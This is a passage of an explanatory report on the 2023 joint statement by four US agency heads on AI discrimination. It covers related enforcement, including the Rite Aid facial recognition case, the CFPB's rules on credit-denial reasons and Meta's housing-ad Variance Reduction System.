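# The four US agency heads behind the April 2023 joint statement on AI

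## What did the four officials declare, and what legal force did it have?

On 25 April 2023, four US government officials published a three-page declaration on artificial intelligence and discrimination. They said that existing discrimination and consumer protection laws, most of them decades old, already covered decisions that companies and public bodies make with software. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the officials did not ask for one.

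Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair methods of competition across most of the economy. Rohit Chopra directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes rules for lenders and other financial firms, supervises them, and enforces consumer finance laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending. Kristen Clarke led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces constitutional and statutory bans on discrimination in housing, education, voting, criminal justice, employment and lending. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national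 origin.

All four officials made much the same point at the launch. Khan said in the FTC's announcement, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." In the release from the CFPB (2023), Burrows promised to keep AI from becoming "a high-tech pathway to discrimination", and Clarke called the occasion "an all hands on deck moment".

In *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, Chopra cited an analysis of 2 million mortgage applications, which found that algorithms were 80 percent more likely to turn down Black families than white families with similar finances. Mortgage companies replied that the researchers did not have all the data that the algorithms use. Chopra saw this reply as an example of the problem, since AI "often feels like black boxes behind brick walls". The missing data could account for part of the gap, but outsiders cannot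 find out how much while the companies keep it private.

### The three-page text

In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues began by defining "automated systems" in deliberately broad terms, as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate workflows and help people complete tasks or make decisions. This definition covers simple scoring formulas as well as large neural networks, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its product is not really AI.

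Each agency then gave examples of its own work. The CFPB cited a circular telling lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse them from the credit laws. The Civil Rights Division cited a statement of interest (a brief giving the Justice Department's view in a lawsuit between other parties) on tenant-screening software. The EEOC cited a document for employers on AI and disability law.

The FTC had the longest entry. It pointed to a 2022 report to Congress, which raised concerns that AI tools can be inaccurate and discriminatory by design, and to orders requiring firms to destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. It also repeated warnings that a company may violate the FTC Act by using automated tools with discriminatory impacts, making unsubstantiated claims about AI, or deploying AI before assessing and reducing the risks. The first warning was legally the boldest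 because lawyers dispute whether the FTC's power over "unfair" practices extends to discrimination.

All these examples predated April 2023. The officials were collecting positions their agencies had already taken, and only the FTC described specific penalties it had imposed.

The statement then listed three sources of discrimination in automated systems. The first was data, which may leave out some groups, reflect past bias or contain errors. A system may also pick up correlations between seemingly neutral data and a protected trait. For example, a lender's model that isn't given an applicant's race can still approximate it from a postal code. The second was opacity, because many systems are "black boxes" whose workings are unclear to most people and sometimes even to the developer. Opacity prevents the developer, the business and the rejected applicant from finding out whether something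 else has skewed a decision, though it does not skew decisions by itself. The third was design and use. Developers do not always know where a customer will use a system, and they may build it on mistaken assumptions about its users, its setting or the procedure it replaces.

At the end of the statement, the four officials pledged to monitor automated systems, promote responsible innovation, and "vigorously use our collective authorities" whether a violation occurred through traditional means or advanced technology.

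### The note at the end

In a short closing note below the pledge, the officials disclaimed nearly all legal effect. They wrote that the document was for information only and gave no technical assistance on how to comply with federal law. It created no new rights or obligations and was not enforceable, so no agency could penalize a company for breaching it. They added that it was not "final agency action", a term from administrative law. Courts will generally review an agency's decision only once it is final and has legal consequences, so a company that disliked the joint statement would have had great trouble challenging it in court.

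To act against a biased hiring tool or credit model, an agency still had to prove a violation of the underlying statute. The pledge also did not bind the officials' successors.

Such a statement can still change behavior, because companies learn from it where investigators intend to look. Law firms passed the message on to clients within weeks. In *AI Has Captured the Attention of the U.S. Public—and Federal Enforcers*, Manatt's lawyers wrote that the contents "may not be novel" but that it was unusual for the heads of such different agencies to present a united front. They advised companies to act on the compliance hints in the text. McDermott (2023) similarly called the joint statement "no simple theater," citing its serious language and the agencies' earlier enforcement. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have reason to take such announcements seriously. Their alerts are good evidence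 that the warning reached corporate legal departments, but weaker evidence that anyone changed a product because of it.

The CFPB also used its press release on the joint statement to remind engineers and data scientists that it had opened a channel for tips about discriminatory algorithms. Given what Chopra had said about black boxes, tips from insiders were one of the few ways to learn of a problem.

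### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

A skewed dataset is not illegal in itself. Whether a skewed result breaks the law depends on which of two kinds of discrimination the statute forbids, and Title VII forbids both.

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of a protected trait. An employer who sets a hiring program to reject women commits it, just as if no software were involved. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. For example, a program that marks down applicants with employment gaps disproportionately excludes women if more women than men have such gaps because they took time off to raise children. Most of the problems that the four officials described under data and design involve disparate impact, which is why much of the later argument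 over AI and civil rights is about it.

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a question-and-answer document published three weeks after the joint statement, explains how a disparate impact case proceeds under Title VII. The first question is whether an employment practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. If it does, the employer may defend the practice by showing that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The practice must evaluate the skills that the particular job requires; a general measure of ability is not enough. If the employer succeeds, the next question is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another procedure that would predict job performance about as well and exclude fewer members of the group.

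A company that develops a hiring model will usually try many versions, and several may perform about equally well. The EEOC warned that an employer might be liable if it considered a less discriminatory version during development and did not adopt it. It also said that employers are, in many cases, responsible for tools they buy from a vendor, and can be liable even if the vendor wrongly assured them that the tool was fair.

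Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule to help answer the opening question, whether the effect is disproportionate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) adopted together with the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

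Take a résumé screener that passes 48 of 80 applicants from one group and 12 of 40 from another. (The numbers are the EEOC's own, from an example about a personality test that an algorithm scores.)

$$\frac{48}{80} = 0.60 \qquad \frac{12}{40} = 0.30 \qquad \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.50 < 0.80$$

The screener fails the test by a wide margin. This supports an initial inference that it disadvantages the second group, and gives the employer a reason to look further. The ratio does not show that anyone intended the result, and it does not show that the screener is unlawful, because the employer has yet to offer a defense. It also does not identify the cause, which might be the training data, the job criteria or who happened to apply.

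The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. With 120 applicants, a gap between 60% and 30% would occur by chance only about once in 500 times if the screener treated both groups alike. If each group had only ten people, with six passing from one and three from the other, the ratio would still be 0.5, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The EEOC allowed for this in the Guidelines, under which a large difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical.

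The opposite error matters more for automated systems, which can process thousands of applicants. If a screener passes 6,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 5,400 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Yet that gap is far larger than chance would plausibly produce among 20,000 people, and about 600 more people in the second group would have passed at the first group's rate. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences can still constitute adverse impact if they are both statistically and practically significant. The EEOC noted that one federal appeals court declined in 2014 to rely on the four-fifths rule for a test with a large sample, and that another held in 2005 that passing the rule does not establish the absence of adverse impact. The commission therefore told employers to ask vendors whether they had used the four-fifths rule or a test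 of statistical significance.

Résumé screeners are usually only the first stage of hiring, but under the Guidelines, agencies look first at the whole process. If the final hires show no adverse impact, the agencies will ordinarily not take action over a single stage, though the Guidelines list exceptions.

The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines themselves, according to the National Law Review, and in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded that they are unconstitutional. That opinion lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), and employers can still face disparate impact claims under Title VII.

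### Five departments join in April 2024

A year after the launch, five cabinet departments joined the statement: Labor, Education, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Health and Human Services. So did the Consumer Protection Branch of the Justice Department's Civil Division, which was leading efforts to prosecute crimes involving generative AI. Ten officials, including the original four, signed the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). The Justice Department's copy is dated 4 April, and the copy on the EEOC's website is dated 3 April, the day Clarke's division hosted a meeting of civil rights officials from across the government. According to the Justice Department, the meeting included officials from six other agencies, among them the Treasury and the Social Security Administration, none of which signed the statement.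 The departments publicized the text on 4 and 5 April.

The 2024 joint statement kept the definition, the three sources of discrimination, the pledge and the closing note unchanged, so it had no more legal force than the first. The agencies did change their examples. The FTC dropped its warning about tools with discriminatory impacts and instead cited a case in which it had banned a company from using facial recognition for surveillance.

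The newcomers differed widely in their powers and records. Health and Human Services had the most binding rules. Its Office for Civil Rights was finishing a rule to keep algorithms from contributing to bias in care, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programs. The final rule, published in May 2024, required hospitals, insurers and others to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients. Another of the department's offices had already issued a rule on the transparency of algorithms in electronic health records. The Food and Drug Administration, also part of the department, had recommended in 2022 guidance that some AI tools for clinical decisions be regulated as medical devices.

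The Labor Department's strength was its access to information. Its Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs polices discrimination by companies that do business with the government, and it had announced that it would analyze AI hiring tools with an adverse impact as it does any other selection procedure. It had also changed its compliance reviews to require contractors to hand over documentation on the systems they use to recruit, screen and hire, including AI (Department of Labor, 2024). Investigators could therefore examine these tools without waiting for a rejected applicant to suspect one. At the end of April, the office followed up with a guide to AI and equal opportunity for contractors. The department's Civil Rights Center covers publicly funded job centers and training programs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act.

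The Department of Housing and Urban Development enforces the Fair Housing Act and relied on guidance, which explains how an agency reads the law but is not binding. It had cautioned landlords against outside screening companies whose algorithms may contain racial bias, lack a proven ability to predict risk, report inaccurate information, or make the decision in the landlord's place. In May 2024 it issued two more guidance documents, one on tenant screening and one on housing advertisements that digital platforms target at particular users.

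The Department of Education listed no rule or guidance on AI. Its Office for Civil Rights enforces the bans on discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, disability or age in programs that receive the department's money. The office said people could take complaints about educational software to its twelve regional offices. It did not publish a document on AI until November 2024, when it gave examples of uses in schools that might lead to an investigation.

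Unlike the other agencies, Homeland Security mainly made a commitment about its own conduct. It cited no statute. Under its Policy Statement 139-06, the department pledged not to build or use AI systems that make or support decisions "based on the inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, sex, nationality and several other traits. The word "inappropriate" meant that the department could still consider these traits where it deemed that proper. Its own Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties was responsible for checking that its activities complied with civil rights law.

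## What did Khan and Chopra do about AI in consumer protection and lending?

Khan's FTC acted on AI mostly through consent orders, which are settlements that bind the company but leave the agency's allegations untested in court. Up to five commissioners vote on each case, and no more than three may belong to one party, so the votes give some idea of which cases had support outside Khan's party. Chopra, the CFPB's sole director, relied more on guidance, which a successor can withdraw.

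### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, eventually in hundreds of stores. The FTC (2023) described how the system worked in the complaint it filed in December 2023. Employees added at least tens of thousands of people to a database, often from blurry security camera stills. The software compared these pictures with customers' faces captured by store cameras and gave each match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, employees received an alert on their phones. The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. Rite Aid's instructions for most people in the database were to ask them to leave and to call the police if they refused.

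The software produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, one database entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

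Rite Aid had not tested the software before using it, and its first vendor had disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications. Under company policy, employees were supposed to record the outcome of each alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two thirds of alerts. Without those records, Rite Aid could not know its error rate, and the FTC could point to thousands of errors but not to the share of alerts that were wrong.

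About 80 percent of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. The FTC did not need to prove discrimination, because it charged Rite Aid with an unfair practice. Its *Decision* (2024) describes that practice as using the technology without reasonable steps to prevent harm. The racial disparities helped show who was likely to be hurt and that the company could have foreseen the harm.

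The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also requires the company to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell customers if it enrolls them in a similar biometric system in the future. A federal court entered the order in February 2024. The commission had approved the case 3-0, but its only members at the time were Khan and two other Democrats.

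### Algorithms built on children's data

The order to delete algorithms had precedents, including the FTC's 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which marketed a weight loss app to children as young as eight. The app recorded children's food intake, weight, names, email addresses and birth dates. The FTC alleged that the companies collected this information without the parental notice and consent that federal rules require for children under 13. The sign-up process encouraged younger children to say they were older. Hundreds of them later corrected their birth dates in the app and kept their access.

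The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had collected illegally, and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The commissioners voted 5-0 to refer the case to the Justice Department, which filed it, and a court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. It was the first children's privacy case with such a remedy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. ("Disgorgement" is the legal term for giving up ill-gotten gains, and COPPA is the children's online privacy law.)

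A company that deletes only the data can keep much of the data's value in the models it trained on that data. The FTC had already acted on this reasoning in 2021, before Khan became chair, in its order against the photo app Everalbum, which had broken its promises to users about facial recognition. Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, welcomed the order because the commission had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep their algorithms. The FTC did not name a particular model when it announced the WW case, so it is unclear how much software WW had to destroy.

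### Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Four concerned false claims about what AI could do, and the commissioners approved each of those 5-0.

The best known was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired or retained any attorneys. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop claiming without evidence that it could replace a professional service. The other three cases involved sellers of online storefronts who promised that AI would help customers earn large sums. According to the FTC, one of these schemes, Ascend, took at least $25 million from consumers, and another, FBA Machine, took more than $15.9 million. Federal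 courts temporarily halted all three. The FTC could have brought much the same cases if the sellers had never mentioned AI, which may be why the cases caused no disagreement.

The fifth case, against Rytr, split the commission 3-2. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, including one that drafted customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the software invented specific details the user had not supplied, which gave subscribers the means to deceive people. It also called the service an unfair practice because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. It did not accuse Rytr of exaggerating what the software could do. Rytr agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews.

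The commissioners disagreed about how far a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do. The majority relied on a doctrine that goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case, in which a manufacturer labeled clothing as wool when it was not. The shops knew this but their customers did not, and the court held the manufacturer responsible. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, replied that a false label can only deceive, but an honest customer could use Rytr's tool to draft an honest review. Ferguson, one of the two Republican commissioners, accepted that a company may be liable for a product with lawful uses if it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will use it to deceive, but he saw no evidence of that in this case. He argued that, by the majority's logic, the makers of pencils and printers would be breaking the law too.

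The majority's best evidence was the number of drafts. Holyoak (2024), the other Republican, noted in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC alleged 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. It is hard to think of an honest reason for over 240,000 drafts from 24 subscribers. But the FTC did not allege that anyone had posted any of them, and Holyoak pointed out that a rough draft can remind an honest reviewer of something worth mentioning. The figures make misuse by some subscribers likely, but they are weaker support for banning the service for everyone, including people who wrote only a few reviews. The majority made the order final in December 2024, and a new commission set it aside a year later, according to Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025).

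### What must a lender tell a rejected applicant?

At the CFPB, Chopra's main contribution on AI concerned lenders' long-standing duty to explain credit denials. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or say that the applicant has a right to ask for them, generally within 30 days. The lender can't just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The reasons help people correct errors and learn what they would need to change, and they make it harder for a lender to hide discrimination.

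A lender with a simple scorecard can easily see where an applicant lost points. This is much harder with a model that combines hundreds of variables, because the effect of one variable may depend on the others. Lenders therefore estimate how much each variable contributed, for example by replacing an applicant's value with a typical one and seeing how the score changes. These estimates can mislead when variables are closely related.

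In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they may not use a complex model if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for rejecting an applicant. A lender that relies on an approximation to explain the model's decisions must be able to check that it is accurate. The CFPB argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires reasons for every rejection and makes no exception for technology, so a lender can't defend itself by saying that it does not understand its own model.

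In September 2023, the CFPB issued a second circular, about the sample form it provides for these notices. The form lists common reasons, and many lenders tick the closest ones. For example, a lender's model might mark down a florist because it predicts that florists' earnings will fall. If the lender ticks "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", the florist will think the problem is their current income, and may apply again after a good year and be rejected for the same undisclosed reason. The CFPB said that the lender must state the actual reason, even if it is not on the form and even if the applicant would be surprised that the lender had considered it.

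Both circulars were guidance, so a lender could dispute the CFPB's reading in court, but the statute itself requires lenders to give reasons. This requirement is a limited safeguard against biased models, because each applicant learns only why the lender rejected that one application. Nobody can tell from a single notice whether the model turns down one group more often than another.

### Advertising, chatbots, home valuations and a savings app

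Chopra's CFPB also applied older law to other uses of algorithms. The CFPB has authority over service providers to financial firms, but federal law exempts companies that merely sell "time or space" for advertisements, such as a newspaper that prints a bank's advertisement for all its readers. In an August 2022 interpretive rule, the CFPB said that the exemption generally does not cover digital platforms that help choose who sees a financial advertisement. Under that interpretation, the CFPB could hold such platforms responsible for unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. An interpretive rule is guidance and creates no new obligations.

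The CFPB's June 2023 report on chatbots had even less legal weight. It estimated that 37 percent of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and warned that customers could receive wrong information or get stuck in repetitive exchanges without reaching a human. The CFPB also warned that a bank may break the law if its chatbot fails to recognize that a customer is disputing a charge, because a dispute may trigger duties with strict deadlines.

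The 2024 rule on automated home valuations was binding. The CFPB issued it with five other federal agencies to meet a requirement Congress set in 2010. Mortgage lenders often use software to estimate what a home is worth, and an estimate that is too low can keep the owner from getting a loan or a better interest rate. The rule requires lenders to have quality controls that support confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest and provide for random testing. Congress had specified those four aims, and the agencies added a fifth, compliance with anti-discrimination law, but let each lender decide how to test for bias.

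One enforcement case from this period did center on an algorithm. Hello Digit offered an app that analyzed customers' checking accounts and automatically moved money into savings. The company promised the app would never transfer more than a customer could afford, and that it would pay any resulting overdraft fees. According to the CFPB, the algorithm regularly caused overdrafts and the company often refused to pay. In August 2022 Hello Digit settled, agreeing to compensate customers and pay a $2.7 million penalty. Like the FTC's case against DoNotPay, the CFPB's case was based on the company's broken promises and did not involve bias.

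### Is discrimination an "unfair" practice?

ECOA covers only credit. Federal law also bans discrimination in housing and employment, but no comparable law covers most other things people buy. Chopra wanted to use the FTC's power over unfair practices to fill this gap. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

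Chopra raised the issue of discriminatory algorithms in a case against Bronx Honda, a car dealer whose managers had allegedly told staff to charge Black and Hispanic customers more. In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020), he argued that the FTC should use its unfairness power against such algorithms too. He gave the hypothetical example of a ride-hailing app that systematically charged women more than men for similar rides at night. In an October speech, *Introductory Remarks of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020), he said that discrimination often meets all three parts of the unfairness test, and that the FTC Act could be a "gap-filler" as AI made more decisions. Hudson Cook correctly objected in *The FTC, Auto Dealers and Credit Discrimination* that the Bronx Honda case involved no algorithm, but Chopra was arguing about future cases.

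Khan's FTC later applied the theory mainly to car dealers, and none of those cases was about AI. In March 2022, Khan and fellow Democrat Rebecca Slaughter wanted to include an unfair-discrimination charge in a settlement with the Napleton dealerships, but the four commissioners deadlocked. By October a third Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya, had joined, and the majority included the charge in a settlement with another dealer, Passport. Passport's employees could reduce the standard 2 percent markup on a customer's loan, and the company did not properly check their reasons. The FTC alleged that over three years, Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similar white customers, and Latino customers paid $235 more.

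The majority reasoned that these customers had suffered a substantial injury, could not reasonably have avoided it, and got no benefit that made up for it. On this view, whether a practice is legal depends on the harm it does, and there is no reason to exclude harm that falls along racial lines.

Phillips (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, supported the other charges against Passport, including one under ECOA for the same markups. He objected that the additional charge brought no extra remedy and only announced a new power. He argued that when Congress bans discrimination, it says so and specifies which groups it protects and in what settings. Section 5 does neither, so he considered the supposed gaps between the civil rights laws to be deliberate limits set by Congress. Phillips warned that the FTC could even sue a music service for recommending more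 male artists than female ones. That example is less troubling than it sounds, because few listeners would suffer a substantial injury. Chopra's ride-hailing example is harder to dismiss, since the women would lose money and might never find out.

Phillips also found a flaw in how the majority applied the test. In an ordinary disparate impact case, the agency would have challenged a practice, such as letting employees reduce the markup, and the company could have defended it, for example as a way to match competitors' offers. The majority instead treated the racial gap itself as the unfair practice. A racial gap has no benefits, so the company would have almost nothing to weigh against the harm. This is a serious objection to how the FTC framed the charge, but a future commission could answer it by challenging the markup policy.

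Chopra had meanwhile brought the theory to the CFPB, whose statute bans unfair practices in nearly the same words as the FTC Act. In March 2022 the CFPB told its examiners to treat discrimination as unfair in all consumer finance, including services that ECOA does not cover, such as bank accounts. The US Chamber of Commerce and several banking groups sued, and in September 2023 a federal court in Texas ruled for them in *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB*.

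The court held that Congress must use clear language to grant such a sweeping power, and that it had not done so. The statute's ban on unfair practices does not mention discrimination, protected groups or disparate impact. Congress had also given the CFPB the job of enforcing ECOA, which shows that it knew how to assign the agency work on discrimination when it wanted to. The FTC applied the same reasoning to Section 5 in its 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, issued under Ferguson's chairmanship. But the Texas decision does not bind other courts. The FTC makes the same point in its statement about district court rulings it disagrees with, which allowed disparate impact claims under ECOA.

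Khan's majority kept using the theory after the Texas ruling. It brought unfair-discrimination charges against another car dealer in October 2023, against the cash-advance app FloatMe in January 2024, and against a third dealer, Coulter, which settled, on 15 August 2024. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from the Coulter charge, and Holyoak (2024) traced the theory to Chopra's speech.

The next day the FTC left the charge out of a very similar case against the dealer Asbury, which had refused to settle. Ferguson concluded that the majority did not want a court to examine its theory. A more ordinary explanation is that the FTC's lawyers may have dropped a charge they didn't need in a contested case, since even the dissenters said it added no remedy. If so, the charge also had little practical use in the Coulter settlement, except as a signal to other companies. Holyoak had warned that businesses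 follow such settlements and may change their practices for fear of being next. No court has ruled on whether the FTC's unfairness power covers discrimination by an algorithm or a car dealer.

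## What did Clarke and Burrows do about AI in housing, hiring and voting?

Clarke's division obtained one large settlement, with Meta, and filed briefs in lawsuits that other people had brought. Burrows's EEOC mostly published advice. Its best-known settlement concerned a simple rule that a person could have applied by hand, and it gave its views on hiring software in a brief it filed in someone else's lawsuit. Neither Clarke nor Burrows took a case about a machine learning system to trial.

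### How Facebook chose who saw a housing advertisement

The Meta case began before Clarke's tenure. The Department of Housing and Urban Development opened it in August 2018 and charged Facebook, as Meta was then called, in March 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so the case went to the Justice Department. Clarke's division and the US Attorney in Manhattan sued on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The Justice Department described the case as its first to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

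The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2022) challenged three parts of Facebook's advertising system. Until 2019, the company let housing advertisers include or exclude users by categories tied to traits such as race and religion. It also offered a tool that found new users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The third part, the delivery algorithm, raised the hardest problem because it could skew an ad's audience even when the advertiser had asked to reach everyone.

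An advertiser's budget rarely pays to reach every eligible user, so Facebook holds an automated auction each time it has space to fill. The formula, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give it, is:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the algorithm's prediction of how likely a user is to click on an advertisement or otherwise respond to it. If the algorithm predicts that Black users are less likely to click on an advertisement for a house, that advertisement wins fewer auctions to appear on their screens. The government argued that past exclusions made this worse, because people who never saw housing advertisements before 2019 could not click on them, so the algorithm would underestimate their interest afterwards.

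To test the algorithm, the department placed more than 150 advertisements for real homes in two adjacent towns near New York City, one over 60 percent Black and the other over 90 percent white. The audience lived nearby and contained equal numbers of Black and white users of similar income, age and sex. Over about 80,000 deliveries, Facebook steered advertisements for homes in the mostly white town toward white users and those for homes in the mostly Black town toward Black users. The department called the steering "substantial and highly statistically significant" but gave no figure for its size.

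Removing protected traits from the data did not solve the problem. In 2019, Facebook stopped giving users' sex to its lookalike tool. Outside researchers then gave the tool an all-male customer list, and the resulting audience was still more than 95 percent male, compared with 99 percent under the old version. Other facts about the users evidently revealed their sex.

The government alleged disparate impact and disparate treatment, claiming for the latter that Facebook had knowingly fed protected traits to its algorithms. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the case settled before a court ruled on either theory.

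### The system Meta agreed to build

Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. In 2021, the company took in about that much advertising revenue every half minute. The changes to its products mattered more. Meta gave up its lookalike tool for housing ads and agreed to build a system called the Variance Reduction System.

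The system checks an advertisement's audience while the advertisement is running. If one group is receiving too few showings, the system adjusts Meta's bids in the auctions to shift delivery toward that group. It judges "too few" by comparing two sets of shares. The eligible share $E_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the advertising that the eligible users saw in the past 30 days, so heavy users count for more. The delivered share $D_g$ is the group's share of this advertisement's showings. The "variance", which differs from the quantity that statisticians call by that name, is half the sum of the gaps:

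$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left| E_g - D_g \right|$$

If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but men receive 40 percent of the showings and women 60 percent, the variance is 10 percent. A tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the eligible shares. Meta gets users' sex from their profiles. It does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal codes.

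In January 2023 the parties agreed on how many housing advertisements had to stay within a variance of 10 percent, and how many within 5 percent. The targets rose in stages. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. The table compares the first period Guidehouse reviewed, from January to April 2023, with the last four months of that year, which are covered in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The figures are for advertisements shown at least 300 times.

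| Limit on variance | Early 2023 target | Early 2023 result | Late 2023 target | Late 2023 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% |

Meta met every target, but at the 10 percent limit for race it did so by little more than a percentage point. Almost a fifth of the advertisements still exceeded that limit, as the agreement allowed. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match confirms the arithmetic and not the underlying data. Guidehouse also found that a fault had made some of Meta's samples of eligible users too small, but concluded that the error could not have changed the outcome.

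Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's data, so they tested the system as ordinary customers. They bought 36 pairs of ads, for products ranging from golf to insurance, and labeled one ad in each pair as housing so that Meta would apply the system to it. They measured the variance for race in 18 of the pairs. Without the system, it exceeded 10 percent in all 18. With the system, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the average delivery of the corrected ads, which makes those ads look somewhat closer to the target than they may have been. Still, ads for golf and hair products would be unlikely to have reached such similar audiences unless the system was working.

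Meta's correction reduced each advertisement's reach by about 10 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching a given number of people by 12 percent. For the hair product, whose uncorrected audience leaned toward Black women, both groups being compared lost viewers in four of six tests. Equalizing shares of a smaller audience poorly serves a law meant to open up housing. The researchers also tried an alternative that split the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, which shows that the loss came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

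The agreement's metric also had weaknesses. It counted showings instead of people, so an algorithm that showed an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score a perfect zero. It also gave an advertisement with 1,000 showings the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues calculated, from the sizes of political advertisements, that by exempting only the biggest campaigns, Meta could leave out 79 percent of all showings and still meet the 81 percent race target for larger advertisements. They did not find that Meta had done this, but the published totals would not reveal it if it had. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, pointed out that the system ignores every protected trait except race and sex, including disability and national origin.

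Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but without the binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product advertisement as housing, about 43 percent of its showings went to Black users. When they labeled it as employment or credit, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent with no correction. The test used only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the court-supervised targets accounted for much of the system's effect.

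Court oversight ran through June 27, 2026, four years after the judge approved the settlement. Unless the court extended that term, the agreement no longer requires Meta to run the system or report on it. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's advertisements.

### Does the Fair Housing Act cover a tenant's score?

On 9 January 2023, the day the department announced the Meta targets, it filed a statement of interest in *Louis v. SafeRent*. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women in Massachusetts who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers, had sued after landlords turned them down. They blamed the SafeRent Score, a number that a screening company calculates partly from credit history and sells to landlords. The women said the score had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants because it counted old debts against them but did not factor in the voucher, which guaranteed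 much of the rent.

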